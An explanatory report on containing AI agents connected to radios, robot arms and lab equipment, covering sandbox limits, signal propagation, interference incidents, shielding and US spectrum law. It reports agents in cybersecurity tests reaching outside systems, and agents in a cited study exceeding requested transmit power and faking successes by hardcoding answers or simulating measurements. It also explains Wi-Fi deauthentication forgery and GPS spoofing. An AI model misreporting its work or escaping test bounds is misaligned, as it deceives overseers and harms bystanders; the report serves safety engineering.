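# Containing AI Agents Whose Actions Reach Bystanders Through Physical Channels

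## Why a software sandbox does not limit physical effects

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by issuing commands to tools. Early agents worked mostly on files, web pages and program code. The usual way to contain them is a sandbox, which is software isolation that limits the files, processes, networks and credentials an agent can use on its host, the computer or virtual machine where its commands run. Developers have since connected agents to radios, robots and laboratory instruments. These tools have effects beyond the hardware through physical channels, such as radio waves, motion, heat, gas or biological material. The effects may reach a bystander, meaning a person or device owner who never agreed to take part.

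Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a hotplate, a swinging robot arm or a transmitter tuned to a rescue frequency. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A sandbox lowers the risk from hazards that an agent could reach only through a forbidden file or connection, but it does little about hazards that the agent can reach through a permitted one.

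### From command to bystander

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a fairly typical sandbox. According to Anthropic, the user sets which files and network domains the agent's shell commands can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits on each command and every process it starts. But local servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common connector that gives agents extra tools, run outside this sandbox with the user's full access, and MCP is one of the usual ways agents reach hardware. An operator can close this gap by running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, but a radio command still passes through.

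RadioShaq, an open-source agent for amateur ("ham") radio, is a detailed example of this route. The US rules in eCFR's *§ 97.3 Definitions* describe amateur radio as a service for self-training, communication and technical investigation by authorised persons with no financial interest. RadioShaq is a hobby project, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates its GitHub mirror to March 2026. It shows that such tools exist, but not how many people use them or how well they work.

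An operator types a request, and a language model breaks it into subtasks. One subtask becomes a call to a tool named `send_audio_over_radio`, with a band, a mode and the audio to send. A permission system can check at this point whether the agent may use that tool, but the operator has allowed it because the system's purpose is to transmit.

The next layer is the driver, the software that translates general instructions into the codes of a particular device. RadioShaq's *Radio Usage* explains that the agent uses a library called Hamlib to set the frequency and mode and to operate push-to-talk, the control that switches a transceiver from receiving to transmitting. The codes travel through a serial port, such as `/dev/ttyUSB0` on a Linux machine. Opening that port triggers the last check that the host can make. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Whitelist Controller* describes one such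 rule, which has four fields: the type of device, its major number, its minor number, and the kinds of access allowed (read, write, or create a device file). The entry `c 188:0 rw` would let a group of processes read from and write to the first USB serial adapter. Because the rule has no field for power, direction or distance, it allows the bytes that key the transmitter at full power as well as those that request the radio's current frequency.

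Containers add little protection against physical effects. Docker, the most familiar container software, lets an operator give a container access to a host device and limit its bytes and operations per second, which protects a disk from overload. But a push-to-talk command is a few bytes long and can start a transmission that lasts for minutes, so a cap on the data rate does not limit the energy the antenna emits. RadioShaq can also reach the radio through a small server program. The check is then a network rule about an address and a port, which does not limit that energy either.

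From the port onwards the sandbox has no part in events. Firmware, the program inside the transceiver, decodes the bytes and keys the amplifier. It may refuse some frequencies, but the manufacturer chose those limits for every buyer of the model, without knowledge of this antenna or these neighbours. The amplifier then drives the antenna and the wave enters the air. For an antenna that radiates *P* watts evenly in all directions, the power crossing each square metre at a distance *d* in open space is

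*S* = *P* / (4π*d*²)

The Icom IC-7300, a transceiver that RadioShaq supports, has a maximum output of 100 watts. Radiated evenly in all directions, that gives about 8 microwatts per square metre at one kilometre and 0.08 at ten. The figure falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles, but it never reaches zero. In practice, walls and hills weaken the signal, but the upper atmosphere can return short-wave signals to the ground thousands of kilometres away. A stranger's receiver on the same frequency picks up whatever arrives. Sandbox rules don't specify the transmitter power or the distance used to calculate these figures.

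Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar problem confined to the network, in which a filter correctly passed traffic to an approved domain and a user's data went out by that route. The engineers concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of every capability available at the approved address. Permission to open a serial port likewise grants everything the radio on the other end can do. Human approval is also a weak fallback. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and a prompt for a radio command would show a band and a message but not who is listening nearby.

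The RadioShaq application has its own checks. RadioShaq's *Response & compliance* lists, by region, the bands on which the software will not transmit; the European list protects aviation, maritime and distress-beacon frequencies, among others. An operator can also cap the gain of a software-defined transmitter, which is off by default, and log every transmission. These measures are sensible, but they cover frequency, signal level and record-keeping, and none takes account of who is in range. The band check also depends on a single setting. If an operator enters `ITU_R1` or `ITU_R3` (codes for two of the world's three radio regions) as the restricted-band region, all restricted-band enforcement stops. The documentation includes a warning about this, but its country table recommends `ITU_R3` for that setting in Asia-Pacific countries that lack their own entry. The operator also chooses whether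 spoken replies wait for human approval or go out automatically.

### Arms, lasers and pipettes

Agents can also act physically through a robot's motors, as they can through an antenna. Strands Robots, an open-source library supported by Amazon Web Services, lets an agent use a robot as one more tool. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* gives an example in which a few lines of code start a simulated UR10e, an industrial arm with a reach of about 1.3 metres, and the agent works out how to pick up a bracket and seat it in a fixture. Changing one argument to `mode="real"` makes the same agent code drive the physical arm. This is convenient for developers, who can test for free in simulation. But a rule that permits the tool permits it in both modes, even though a mistake in real mode moves a metal arm instead of just wasting some computing time.

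The library can also network several robots. An agent can then find machines it has not connected to before, send instructions to one or all of them, and trigger an emergency stop across the fleet. With a cloud connection, the host and the arm may be in different cities, and someone monitoring the host cannot see the floor around the robot.

Laboratories have gone further in connecting different kinds of machines. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical equipment. Anthropic began the standard with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The standard reduces each device's commands to two kinds, "read" (such as getting the temperature) and "write" (such as setting it). At Carnegie Mellon University an agent used the standard to run dose-response experiments about three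 times faster than before. The agent controlled a liquid handler (a machine that measures and transfers small volumes of liquid), a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, all spread over three incompatible computers. QuEra, a quantum computing company, gave an agent control over parts of its laser system.

On the host, "set temperature" is a short message whatever number it contains. The standard therefore has each driver produce a reference file, which a sandbox lacks, listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and what safety limits the driver will enforce. The user supplies much of this information, either by typing it in or by answering an agent's questions, so the file may well omit a limit that nobody thought to declare. Approving single commands also loses some of its meaning when one command can run a whole procedure. In one trial, Anthropic's model Claude learned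 to align a laser by trial and error, then wrote a script that performs the whole alignment as one command.

Agents can also misread the physical situation. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude recognize that the resulting errors were physical failures and not software bugs. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. The harm in that case was presumably some spoiled samples, but an agent that responds to a physical fault by repeating the command could do more damage with a heater or a gas valve.

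### How the physical channels differ

A person who shares a wall with a transmitter needs different protection from one who shares a ventilation duct with a chemistry bench. Most of the difference comes from how far the effect reaches, how fast it arrives, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the victim can tell where it came from. The entries below are typical cases, and power, quantity and surroundings can change any of them.

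| Channel | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Can the victim find the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Metres to thousands of kilometres | Speed of light | Ends with the transmission; a missed emergency call stays missed | Rarely without special equipment; it resembles a faulty device |
| Motion | The length of an arm, or the range of a vehicle or drone | Up to metres per second, more for drones | Injury and breakage remain | Usually at once, since the machine is in view |
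| Heat | Centimetres to metres; a fire can take a building | Seconds to hours | Equipment cools; burns and fire damage remain | Often, unless the fire destroys the evidence |
| Gas | A room, or a stretch of ground downwind | The speed of the moving air | Ventilation dilutes it; exposure has already happened | Hard if the gas has no smell |
| Biological material | As far as air, water, surfaces or people carry it | Hours to weeks | Poor where the organism can multiply | Very hard; symptoms may appear days later |

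The speed of a physical effect determines whether a person can intervene. A radio wave travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so any limit on it must be in place before the agent sends the command. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in half a second, which is enough time for a sensor to trigger a brake but hardly enough for a supervisor to react and click a mouse. A slow gas leak may leave minutes for an alarm to work, if someone has installed a detector for that gas.

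The operator may not learn of harm that bystanders cannot trace to its source. People near a robot see what hit them and complain to its owner. Someone whose wireless network drops out is more likely to restart the router than to suspect an experiment two floors up. Radio interference is hard to trace and has the longest immediate reach of the five channels, so the operator may mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of harm. Biological material is the only channel, apart from cases where a fire starts, in which the effect can grow after the agent has stopped. In the others, switching off the source limits the total released.

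### What closing the host can and cannot stop

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had reached people or systems outside those tests. Tuquero's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) recounts these events for general readers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its incidents to internet access left open by mistake, and specialists quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. AISI's *Incident Report* records that staff ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the first alert.

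Isolation could not recall traffic that had already gone out, but it stopped any more from leaving, because everything the agents sent had to pass through machines that the institute controlled. Each network packet also carries a destination address, so a filter can drop the packets bound for strangers and pass the rest while the test continues. The finer network controls that AISI is now building depend on being able to filter packets this way.

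A software sandbox cannot separate the intended effect of a radio wave or a moving arm from its effect on bystanders, because both come from the same authorised output. The transmission that reaches the operator's receiver also reaches the neighbour's, and no setting on the host can remove only the part that reaches the neighbour's. The host can withhold the command, which stops the work, or send a weaker one, if somebody has worked out how weak it must be. Shielding and directional antennas can separate the two effects, but they are physical hardware around and behind the transmitter, not part of a software sandbox.

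Shutting down the host can make matters worse. With many transceivers, the computer sends one code to start transmitting and another to stop. If an operator kills the agent's process between the two, the radio may keep transmitting until someone notices or its own timer, if set, runs out. Engineers plan for such failures by choosing a safe state, the condition equipment should go into when something goes wrong. A transmitter should switch off, but the fan must keep running in a fume cupboard full of vapour, the cooling must stay on for a reaction that produces its own heat, and a drone in flight must land before anyone cuts its motors. The safe state depends on the equipment and its surroundings, and ending a process on the host does not put the equipment into that state.

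An interlock is a device on the equipment itself that physically prevents an action unless a safety condition holds, such as a switch that cuts a laser's power when someone opens the enclosure. The switch responds only to the door, so it works the same way whether a command came from a careful technician, a confused agent or an intruder. A limit set in a configuration file is weaker, because an agent with permission to edit the file can change it.

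Whether an operator installs such protection depends partly on who is harmed when it is missing. The neighbour's lost connection is an externality, a harm that an activity causes to people who are not party to it. The operator benefits from the test and may never hear of the damage. Owners notice when a misconfigured sandbox fails, because they tend to lose files or credentials or have a secret leaked. But an agent that transmits too strongly does its owner no harm until a neighbour or a regulator traces the signal.

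## How radio signals escape a test, and the incidents this has caused

A radio test can disturb a neighbour only if enough of its signal reaches the neighbour's receiver. Before turning on the transmitter, engineers can estimate how much will reach it. For ordinary Wi-Fi equipment, they would find that a signal meant to cross a workbench can remain usable more than a kilometre away in open air.

### How far a test signal carries

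Radio engineers measure power in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Levels in dBm are relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 milliwatt, 20 dBm is 100 milliwatts and −80 dBm is ten trillionths of a watt. Because the scale is logarithmic, engineers can add the gains along a signal's path and subtract the losses.

Distance usually causes the largest loss. In open space, with nothing in the way,

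loss in dB = 20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 32.44

The first term is the spreading of the wave, which weakens the signal by 6 dB each time the distance doubles. The second term arises because an ideal antenna that receives equally from every direction collects power from an area of λ²/4π, where λ is the wavelength, so it collects less at higher frequencies. Multiplying that area by the power per square metre, *P*/(4π*d*²), gives a received power of *P*(λ/4π*d*)². The constant 32.44 is what remains when distance is in kilometres and frequency is in megahertz.

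A Wi-Fi transmitter on 2437 MHz, the centre of channel 6, might have an equivalent isotropically radiated power (EIRP) of 20 dBm. EIRP is the transmitter's power with the antenna's focusing effect included. At 100 metres, the three terms are −20, 67.7 and 32.4, which add up to a loss of about 80 dB, so the received level is 20 − 80 = −60 dBm. At one metre, the loss is 40 dB and the received level is −20 dBm.

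Receivers can work with far less than that. The Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11, requires a device to decode signals sent at the slowest ordinary rate on a 20 MHz channel when they arrive at −82 dBm, and many products can decode weaker ones. The example transmitter's signal falls to −82 dBm at about 1.2 kilometres.

If the operator puts the transmitter in a metal test box with 60 dB of shielding, one millionth of the power escapes. The level one metre from the box is then −80 dBm, and a laptop on the next desk may still decode the signal. In this formula, 60 dB of shielding weakens the signal as much as a 1,000-fold increase in distance, so the laptop receives the same power as it would from an unshielded transmitter a kilometre away.

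| Distance | Open air | Behind a wall that absorbs 15 dB | Transmitter in a 60 dB box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −20 dBm | −35 dBm | −80 dBm |
| 10 m | −40 dBm | −55 dBm | −100 dBm |
| 100 m | −60 dBm | −75 dBm | −120 dBm |
| 1 km | −80 dBm | −95 dBm | −140 dBm |

Walls block less of a signal than people tend to expect. As a rough guide for this frequency, a plasterboard partition absorbs 3 or 4 dB, a brick wall 6 to 10, and reinforced concrete 15 or more. Plasterboard therefore weakens the signal less than doubling the distance would. Metal-coated window glass can block as much as concrete, but plain glass blocks very little, and signals also leave through doors and stairwells. Reflections make the level at any one spot several decibels higher or lower than the formula predicts, so a careful operator adds a margin.

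The antennas at both ends affect how strong the received signal is. Replacing a small whip antenna (2 dB of gain) with a panel antenna (14 dB) adds 12 dB in the direction the panel faces, which quadruples the range there unless someone turns the transmitter down to match. The software on the host may have no record of the change. A directional antenna sends less power to the sides and back, often 15 to 25 dB less, but a neighbour behind it still receives some of the signal. The figures in the table assume a receiving antenna with no gain, so a neighbour with a 10 dB antenna on the roof would receive 10 dB more.

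### What the signal does when it arrives

A stray transmission can disrupt a stranger's network just by taking up airtime. Wi-Fi devices share a channel by listening first and waiting while another device transmits. A device must treat the channel as busy if it detects the start of a Wi-Fi transmission at −82 dBm or above, or other radio energy at −62 dBm or above. A test that transmits continuously can therefore silence a nearby network even if its signal is too weak to drown out the network's own. The neighbour's router is following the standard, but its owner sees only a slow or dead connection. Jamming is a cruder form of interference in which the unwanted signal is so strong that the receiver cannot pick out the wanted one. If a laptop receives its router's signal at −65 dBm, the signal from the example transmitter 100 metres away in the open is already stronger.

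Forged control messages need much less power and time. Wi-Fi networks depend on short management messages, including deauthentication messages, which disconnect a device from its network. If a network does not protect these messages, the device cannot verify that they came from its own router, so a third party can forge them. A forged message only has to be decodable, and the −80 dBm that leaks from the test box could be enough. Networks that use the newer WPA3 security standard add a cryptographic check, called protected management frames, that lets a device reject forgeries. Many older networks and devices lack this check, and it does not prevent interference from a transmitter that occupies the channel.

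A third kind of harm comes from signals that look valid but carry false information, such as a fake Wi-Fi network with a plausible name or a fake satellite signal that gives a phone the wrong position or date. The receiver shows no fault because the signal is in the correct format and the receiver has processed it correctly.

Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because GPS signals reach the ground at about −128.5 dBm, roughly 46 dB weaker than the Wi-Fi minimum. At the main civilian GPS frequency of 1575.42 MHz, a signal loses about 56 dB over ten metres, so a source of about 60 trillionths of a watt would match the strength of the real satellite signals at that distance. A leak that is negligible in a Wi-Fi test can therefore be far too large in a GPS test. A phone may also keep a false position or date after the transmission stops.

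The safe signal level for a test therefore depends on which harm the operator is trying to prevent. The operator has to make a forged or false signal too weak for any nearby receiver to decode. Staying well below the strength of a neighbour's own signal may be enough to avoid drowning out their network.

### Delta Flight 591

On 10 August 2026, an unauthorised Wi-Fi network appeared aboard Delta Air Lines Flight 591, a Boeing 757 flying from Las Vegas to Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Unauthorized Wi-Fi network found on Delta flight after DEF CON* (2026) reports that the aircraft carried 199 passengers and six crew. DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, had ended in Las Vegas the day before. CyberScoop's *Delta investigates in-flight Wi-Fi spoofing* quotes crew messages that name the network as "Delta WiFi Fast" and accuse a passenger of trying to scam the others. The cabin crew switched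 off the aircraft's own Wi-Fi for about 30 minutes. They declared no emergency, and Delta said that the flight's safety was never in question and that nobody had hacked its systems.

The technical details are less certain. SC Media's *Delta Air Lines investigates rogue Wi-Fi network on flight from DEF CON* (2026), summarizing reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, alleges that passengers used deauthentication to disrupt the real network and then showed people a fake page designed to collect Google logins. If so, the incident combined forged control messages with a false network. Delta initially confirmed only that a network it did not operate was briefly present. It did not establish who set up the network or whether anyone lost personal information.

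Reports disagree about what happened when the plane landed. SC Media reported that federal authorities and airport police boarded the aircraft, questioned suspects and seized equipment. The FBI's Atlanta office told Ars Technica that it was looking into the matter and that there had been no arrests, and officials said FBI agents did not meet the flight at the gate (*DEF CON crowd suspected in fake-hotspot attack on Delta flight*, 2026). Both versions could be true if officers from other agencies went aboard, but no public statement confirms this. No findings about the culprit, the method or any stolen data appear to have come out since August.

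An aircraft cabin is a bad place for such an experiment because the passengers cannot move out of range. A Boeing 757 is about 47 metres long, and in open air even a one-milliwatt transmitter at one end would produce a signal of about −74 dBm at the other, which is strong enough for a phone to decode. Passengers who never joined the false network also lost service, because the crew responded by turning off the real one.

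DEF CON's head of press told CyberScoop that several similar deauthentication attacks had also affected the conference's operations that year. Although people go to DEF CON to learn about attacks, the head of press said the organisers would have removed and banned anyone they caught carrying one out.

### The insulin pump and the leaking simulator

Bluetooth accessories such as headphones broadcast short announcements so that nearby phones can offer to connect. In the autumn of 2023, hobbyists worked out how to send floods of fake announcements from the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized radio tool, and later from an ordinary Android phone. This caused a stream of pop-ups on other people's screens, which at first looked like a prank.

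At Midwest FurFest, a fan convention held late that year, the flooding seems to have reached more important devices. Toulas writes in *‘Wall of Flippers’ detects Flipper Zero Bluetooth spam attacks* that attendees reported severe disruption to Square payment readers, trouble with hearing aids and heart monitors, and a crash of an insulin pump controller, the handheld unit the wearer uses to set and monitor doses. Many pumps keep delivering a programmed dose if the controller fails, but the wearer may lose the usual way to change it.

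The evidence is fairly thin, because it rests on social media posts by people at the event, and the article gives no medical outcome and identifies no culprit. A prank is the most likely explanation, but this is unproven. The mechanism is well established. Bastille, a company that sells wireless threat detection, notes that Apple has since fixed the flaw that let such floods crash its devices. That fix does not repair other companies' products, such as hearing aids, and Bastille still lists payment readers and medical accessories among the things a flood can disrupt.

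The better-documented case of accidental harm occurred on 28 September 2017 at the ION GNSS+ satellite navigation conference in Portland, Oregon. An exhibitor was running a simulator, a device that generates artificial satellite signals for testing receivers. It had six output ports and no antenna. One port fed the device under test through a cable, and plastic caps covered the other five. Enough signal escaped through the caps for phones to lock on to it within a radius of about two blocks of exhibition booths. The simulator was set to a location in Europe and the date 12 January 2014.

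Scott's *Spoofing Incident Report* describes how many phones nearby behaved oddly from around 10 a.m. Several models accepted the false position, and one also accepted the false date. On that model, email stopped working and very old text messages appeared, possibly because the phones now treated their security certificates as invalid. Restarting the phones in the hall did not help. One owner spent two hours at a service centre, where staff wiped the phone and reinstalled its software. Another reset the date by hand, one day at a time, which took about 1,348 steps according to Scott's *An Example of Misplaced Trust* (2017). Scott's own phone still showed a European position an hour and a half after exposure, and it recovered after about four minutes of receiving real satellite signals.

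That afternoon Scott, a navigation consultant, borrowed a directional detector from a nearby booth and found the simulator within a couple of minutes. Recognising the problem had taken hours, even though the hall was full of experts and the conference programme covered this kind of interference. The exhibitor had used a cabled connection, one of the standard precautions, but on only one port in six.

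At the Geneva Motor Show in March 2019, many cars showed their location as Buckingham, England, and the year as 2036. Jalopnik's *Geneva Auto Show Spoofed to England and 2036* (2019) reported at the time that nobody could explain it. The pattern's resemblance to the Portland leak makes a simulator or similar test source plausible but does not prove it.

### GPS disruptions near Denver and Dallas

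Indoor leaks affect dozens or hundreds of people, but a single transmitter near Denver International Airport disrupted GPS over a much larger area for about 33 hours, starting on 21 January 2022. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022), an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the disruption to an emitter unintentionally transmitting on the main civilian GPS frequency. It affected receivers up to about 50 nautical miles away on the ground and about 230 nautical miles away in the air, at altitudes up to about 36,000 feet.

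The larger figure is close to the radio horizon, the distance beyond which the curve of the Earth hides a ground transmitter from an aircraft at that height. This suggests that the interference was limited by line of sight rather than by the signal weakening with distance.

Pilots were the first to notice the interference, and GPS World's *What happened to GPS in Denver?* matches 19 formal safety reports to the event. One crew in poor visibility lost its autopilot 200 to 300 feet above the ground and abandoned the landing. Another received an abrupt collision-avoidance instruction with no earlier warning. Air traffic controllers at first wrongly blamed 5G telephone networks. On the ground, the interference affected rail traffic and a radio system with no backup timing. A second radio system had backup clocks, but they drifted apart during the outage until its towers could no longer work together.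 CISA records no accidents or injuries, and many systems switched to other sources of time with little or no loss of service.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) eventually located the emitter and coordinated its shutdown. Officials confirmed that it was not 5G but refused to say what it was. The public record therefore shows that a device failed, but not which one or why.

The disruption near Dallas nine months later has no known cause. *Characterization of ADS-B Performance Under GNSS Interference* (Liu, Walter and colleagues, 2022) places it between 17 and 20 October 2022 and describes it as intermittent. Ars Technica's *GPS interference caused the FAA to reroute Texas air traffic. Experts stumped* reported that an official warning called GPS unreliable within 40 nautical miles of Dallas-Fort Worth airport, that a runway was closed and that aircraft were rerouted. According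 to Bloomberg's *Dallas Air Traffic Rerouted as FAA Probes Faulty GPS Signals* (2022), the runway reopened on the Tuesday, and Southwest Airlines, which flies from another airport nearby, noticed no disruption.

The Wall Street Journal (2024) later reported more serious consequences, saying that some aircraft had gone off course and that one had come too close to another on final approach, in a minor violation of federal rules. Liu and colleagues found that most of the affected flights lay in two opposite directions from the estimated source, which would fit a directional antenna. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, says in *DHS Report on Denver Jamming* that the interference lasted 44 hours and ended on its own, and that nobody found the source.

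The Denver incident's cause is probably the more typical of the two, though its scale is not. GPS World's *One GPS mystery solved another remains* cites a two-year European Union study that found hundreds of thousands of potentially harmful signals and judged only about ten percent intentional. Poorly tuned electrical and electronic equipment produced the rest.

### AI agents and radio harm so far

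None of these events is known to have been an authorised security test. The Portland leak came from a product simulator, the Denver incident was an equipment fault, the Bluetooth flooding was probably a prank, and the Flight 591 incident is still being investigated as a possible attack. No cause has been established for the Dallas and Geneva incidents. No public account connects an AI agent with any of these events.

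As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which an AI agent's radio transmissions harmed bystanders. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe with radios, because few have had access to transmitters and victims can rarely trace radio interference. Official records also have gaps. According to *GPS Disruptions*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the Department of Transportation identified 196 potential GPS interference incidents between January 2020 and May 2022, but its process did not produce complete and accurate information.

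In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, control of a bench of real radios at the National University of Singapore. Each model attempted four tasks, first with ordinary coding tools and then through a system that enforced power and frequency limits in code. The simplest task was to transmit an unmodulated signal at 868 MHz and 0 dBm (one milliwatt).

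Without the enforced limits, the agents transmitted at up to about 19 dB more than the task asked for, which is about 80 times the power. In open space, a neighbour 89 metres away would then receive the signal strength the operator expected at ten metres. A likely reason is that a software-defined radio usually takes a gain setting rather than a power in milliwatts, so the agent has to know how that particular unit converts gain to power. When the system enforced the limits, every run transmitted at the requested power. Shah and colleagues report no harm to anyone, and their study is small, with a single run for each combination of model, task and condition.

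The same experiment shows why an operator should not rely on the agent's own account of a transmission. In seven of the 24 runs without the system, an agent reported a success that independent hardware checks did not support. Some wrote the expected answer into their code, and others generated the "measurement" in software. All seven cases came from the two smallest models. The 19 dB figure points to a separate risk, that a transmission can be too strong without anyone intending it.

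Long transmissions add to the risk. In the prompt they published for a version of their hardest task, Shah and colleagues told the agent to keep the transmitter on continuously. That is reasonable on a supervised bench, where the instruments need a steady signal to measure, but in a block of flats it could occupy part of a shared band for as long as the agent kept working. With agents for wireless security testing, such as the one in *WiFiPenTester* (2026), forged messages could also reach the wrong network.

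### Cables, shielded rooms and a receiver outside

The surest way to avoid radio harm is not to transmit. Much useful work needs only a receiver, including surveying busy channels, decoding the operator's own signals and looking for interference. But a device set to "scan" in software may still transmit, because many Wi-Fi devices look for networks by sending short requests. A single command can also switch a transceiver from receiving to transmitting. An agent cannot transmit through receive-only hardware, such as the inexpensive RTL-SDR, whatever commands it sends. Receive-only work does not disconnect anyone, but it can still intrude on strangers because it may capture their traffic.

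When a test has to transmit, the operator can send the signal through a coaxial cable instead of an antenna, with attenuators that turn most of the power into heat. If a transmitter produces 20 dBm and the receiver works best at −50 dBm, the path needs 70 dB of loss. The attenuators also protect the receiver, since the full output would damage many receivers. Several cabled paths with different delays can imitate the reflections of a real building.

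Cabled tests leak radio power wherever the metal path has a gap, such as a loose connector, a poorly shielded cable or an open port. The Portland simulator leaked through an open port. Each unused port needs a terminator, a small load that absorbs the power, because a plastic cap only keeps out dust. Many products also have more than one antenna. An operator who connects a cable to a router's first antenna socket may leave its second antenna transmitting as usual, and a laptop's antennas are easy to miss because they are usually hidden in the lid.

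*RemoteRF* (Ge and Roberts, 2026) describes a shared radio platform at the University of California, Los Angeles, with both cabled and over-the-air equipment. Its intended users include AI agents. The server can cap transmit power and restrict frequencies, and administrators can fit filters and attenuators to the radios. Researchers can try an idea on a pair of radios connected by cable before moving to antennas.

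Users can move a test from cable to air by changing only the device name in their script, so a one-word mistake can turn a contained test into a broadcast. The platform lets administrators give different groups of users access to different devices, so an operator could withhold the radios with antennas from an agent until a person has reviewed the cabled results. The scope, the written statement of what the agent may do, should then treat the two sets of radios as different equipment. The fitted attenuators are a stronger protection, since no script can remove them.

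Devices that have built-in antennas, or that need to be tested with their antennas working, belong in a shielded box or room, a continuous metal enclosure that reflects and absorbs radio waves. Thermal noise in a 20 MHz channel is about −101 dBm. By the earlier calculation, an operator who wants to keep a 20 dBm transmitter's signal 10 dB below that level needs about 91 dB of shielding if the nearest stranger's receiver is one metre away, or 71 dB if it is ten metres away. A 60 dB box is not enough at either distance.

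Shielding figures also apply only at the frequency of the test and with the door shut. At 2437 MHz half a wavelength is about six centimetres, and a slot of that length, such as one left by a worn door seal or a badly fitted panel, can let a good deal of signal through even if it is very narrow. A less visible leak is a power or network cable that passes through the wall without a filter, which can pick up the signal inside and radiate it outside. Optical fibre carries data through without conducting radio energy. The room also needs an interlock that cuts the transmitter's power when the door opens.

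Lower power makes all of these measures more effective. In open air, the example transmitter's signal stays above the −82 dBm minimum for about 1.2 kilometres at 20 dBm, about 120 metres at 0 dBm and around 12 metres at −20 dBm. With the transmitter at −20 dBm inside the 60 dB box, the level one metre away falls to −120 dBm. This is safe enough for most Wi-Fi work but not for GPS, because −120 dBm is still stronger than the real satellite signals. A transmitter can also comply with legal power limits and still disrupt the flat next door. The protection from low power is lost if software raises the power again, as the agents in Singapore did.

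The operator also needs a monitoring receiver outside the enclosure, ideally where the nearest bystander would be, because none of these precautions shows whether the signal has stayed inside. Before the test, someone can send a harmless signal on a permitted frequency at a known power and measure it outside with the door open, then again with the door shut. The difference is the shielding the room provides that day, which may be well below the catalogue figure. If the receiver can't detect the signal with the door shut, the measurement gives only a lower limit on the shielding.

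A monitor for leaks has to suit the signal. GPS transmissions arrive weaker than the thermal noise in their band, and receivers recover them only by matching them against a known code. A false GPS signal can therefore mislead a phone without showing up on an ordinary spectrum display. A better detector would be an ordinary GPS receiver outside the test box, with an alarm for sudden jumps in position or date, such as the one in Portland, where the date moved back by more than three years.

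Detection can be very fast when someone is monitoring for interference. Aircraft regularly broadcast their position and a measure of its reliability, and Liu and colleagues later used these broadcasts to study the Denver event, in which the emitter stayed on for 33 hours. They found that the first 30 seconds of data gave a good initial estimate of the transmitter's location, although the method depends on where aircraft are. A laboratory has a much easier problem because it knows which transmitter to suspect and can connect the monitor directly to that transmitter's power supply.

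In *Agentic RDZ*, Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to supervise experiments in a radio dynamic zone, an area where researchers may transmit outside the usual spectrum rules as long as they protect existing users. In their demonstration, a monitoring agent detected an emission violation from live measurements, and a second agent chose a correction that brought interference back within its limit while the experiment continued. Fixed rules that the agents cannot weaken determine what they may do. This is a sensible precaution because the paper lists unpredictable reasoning among the approach's practical limits.

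A monitor can react only after a signal has escaped. Monitoring still works reasonably well against a transmitter stuck on the wrong frequency, because cutting the power after a second spares the neighbours hours of interference. It helps much less against a forged deauthentication message, which lasts a fraction of a millisecond and disconnects a neighbour's device before any alarm can sound. Tests that involve forged or false signals therefore need a cable or shielded room already tested for leaks, with the outside receiver used to detect a door seal or connector that fails later.

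## Spectrum rules: what a radio operator owes to strangers

Cables, shielded rooms and outside receivers protect neighbours only if the operator chooses to use them. Radio law applies either way, and it regulates the frequency, strength and location of transmissions, which a software sandbox does not control. Most countries ban transmitting by default and then grant permissions, each with technical limits and usually a duty to stop if the signal disturbs a protected service.

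### The US ban and its exceptions

In the United States, section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934 bans radio transmission except under the Act and with a licence. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), keeps all radio channels under federal control and allows people to use them but not to own them. Section 302a empowers the FCC to regulate devices that could cause interference, and it forbids anyone to make, import, sell or use a device that breaks those regulations. Section 333, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Willful or malicious interference*, bans such interference with any station that the government operates or that has a licence or other authorisation under the Act.

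Part 15 of the FCC's rules lets people use low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth headphones without an individual licence. eCFR's *General conditions of operation* requires that these devices cause no harmful interference and accept any interference they receive, including from other unlicensed devices. Harmful interference is radio energy that seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts an authorised service, or endangers a safety service. If an FCC representative notifies an operator that a device is causing harmful interference, the operator must switch it off until the cause is fixed.

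These conditions protect some people from interference more than others. A Wi-Fi test that degrades an airport radar has to stop. A test that only crowds a neighbour's Wi-Fi channel probably breaks no rule, because the neighbour's router is also unlicensed and has no right to a clear channel.

### An agent with a radio in an office

Suppose a company in a US office block connects an AI agent to a software-defined radio, whose signals come from a program instead of fixed circuits. The radio can transmit Wi-Fi, a pager message or a fake GPS signal, depending on the code the agent writes.

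The company is the operator in this case. Section 301 applies to persons, and the experimental licensing rules in eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service* define a person as an individual, a state or local government, or certain organisations, such as partnerships and corporations. An agent is none of these, so it cannot hold a licence or answer for a violation.

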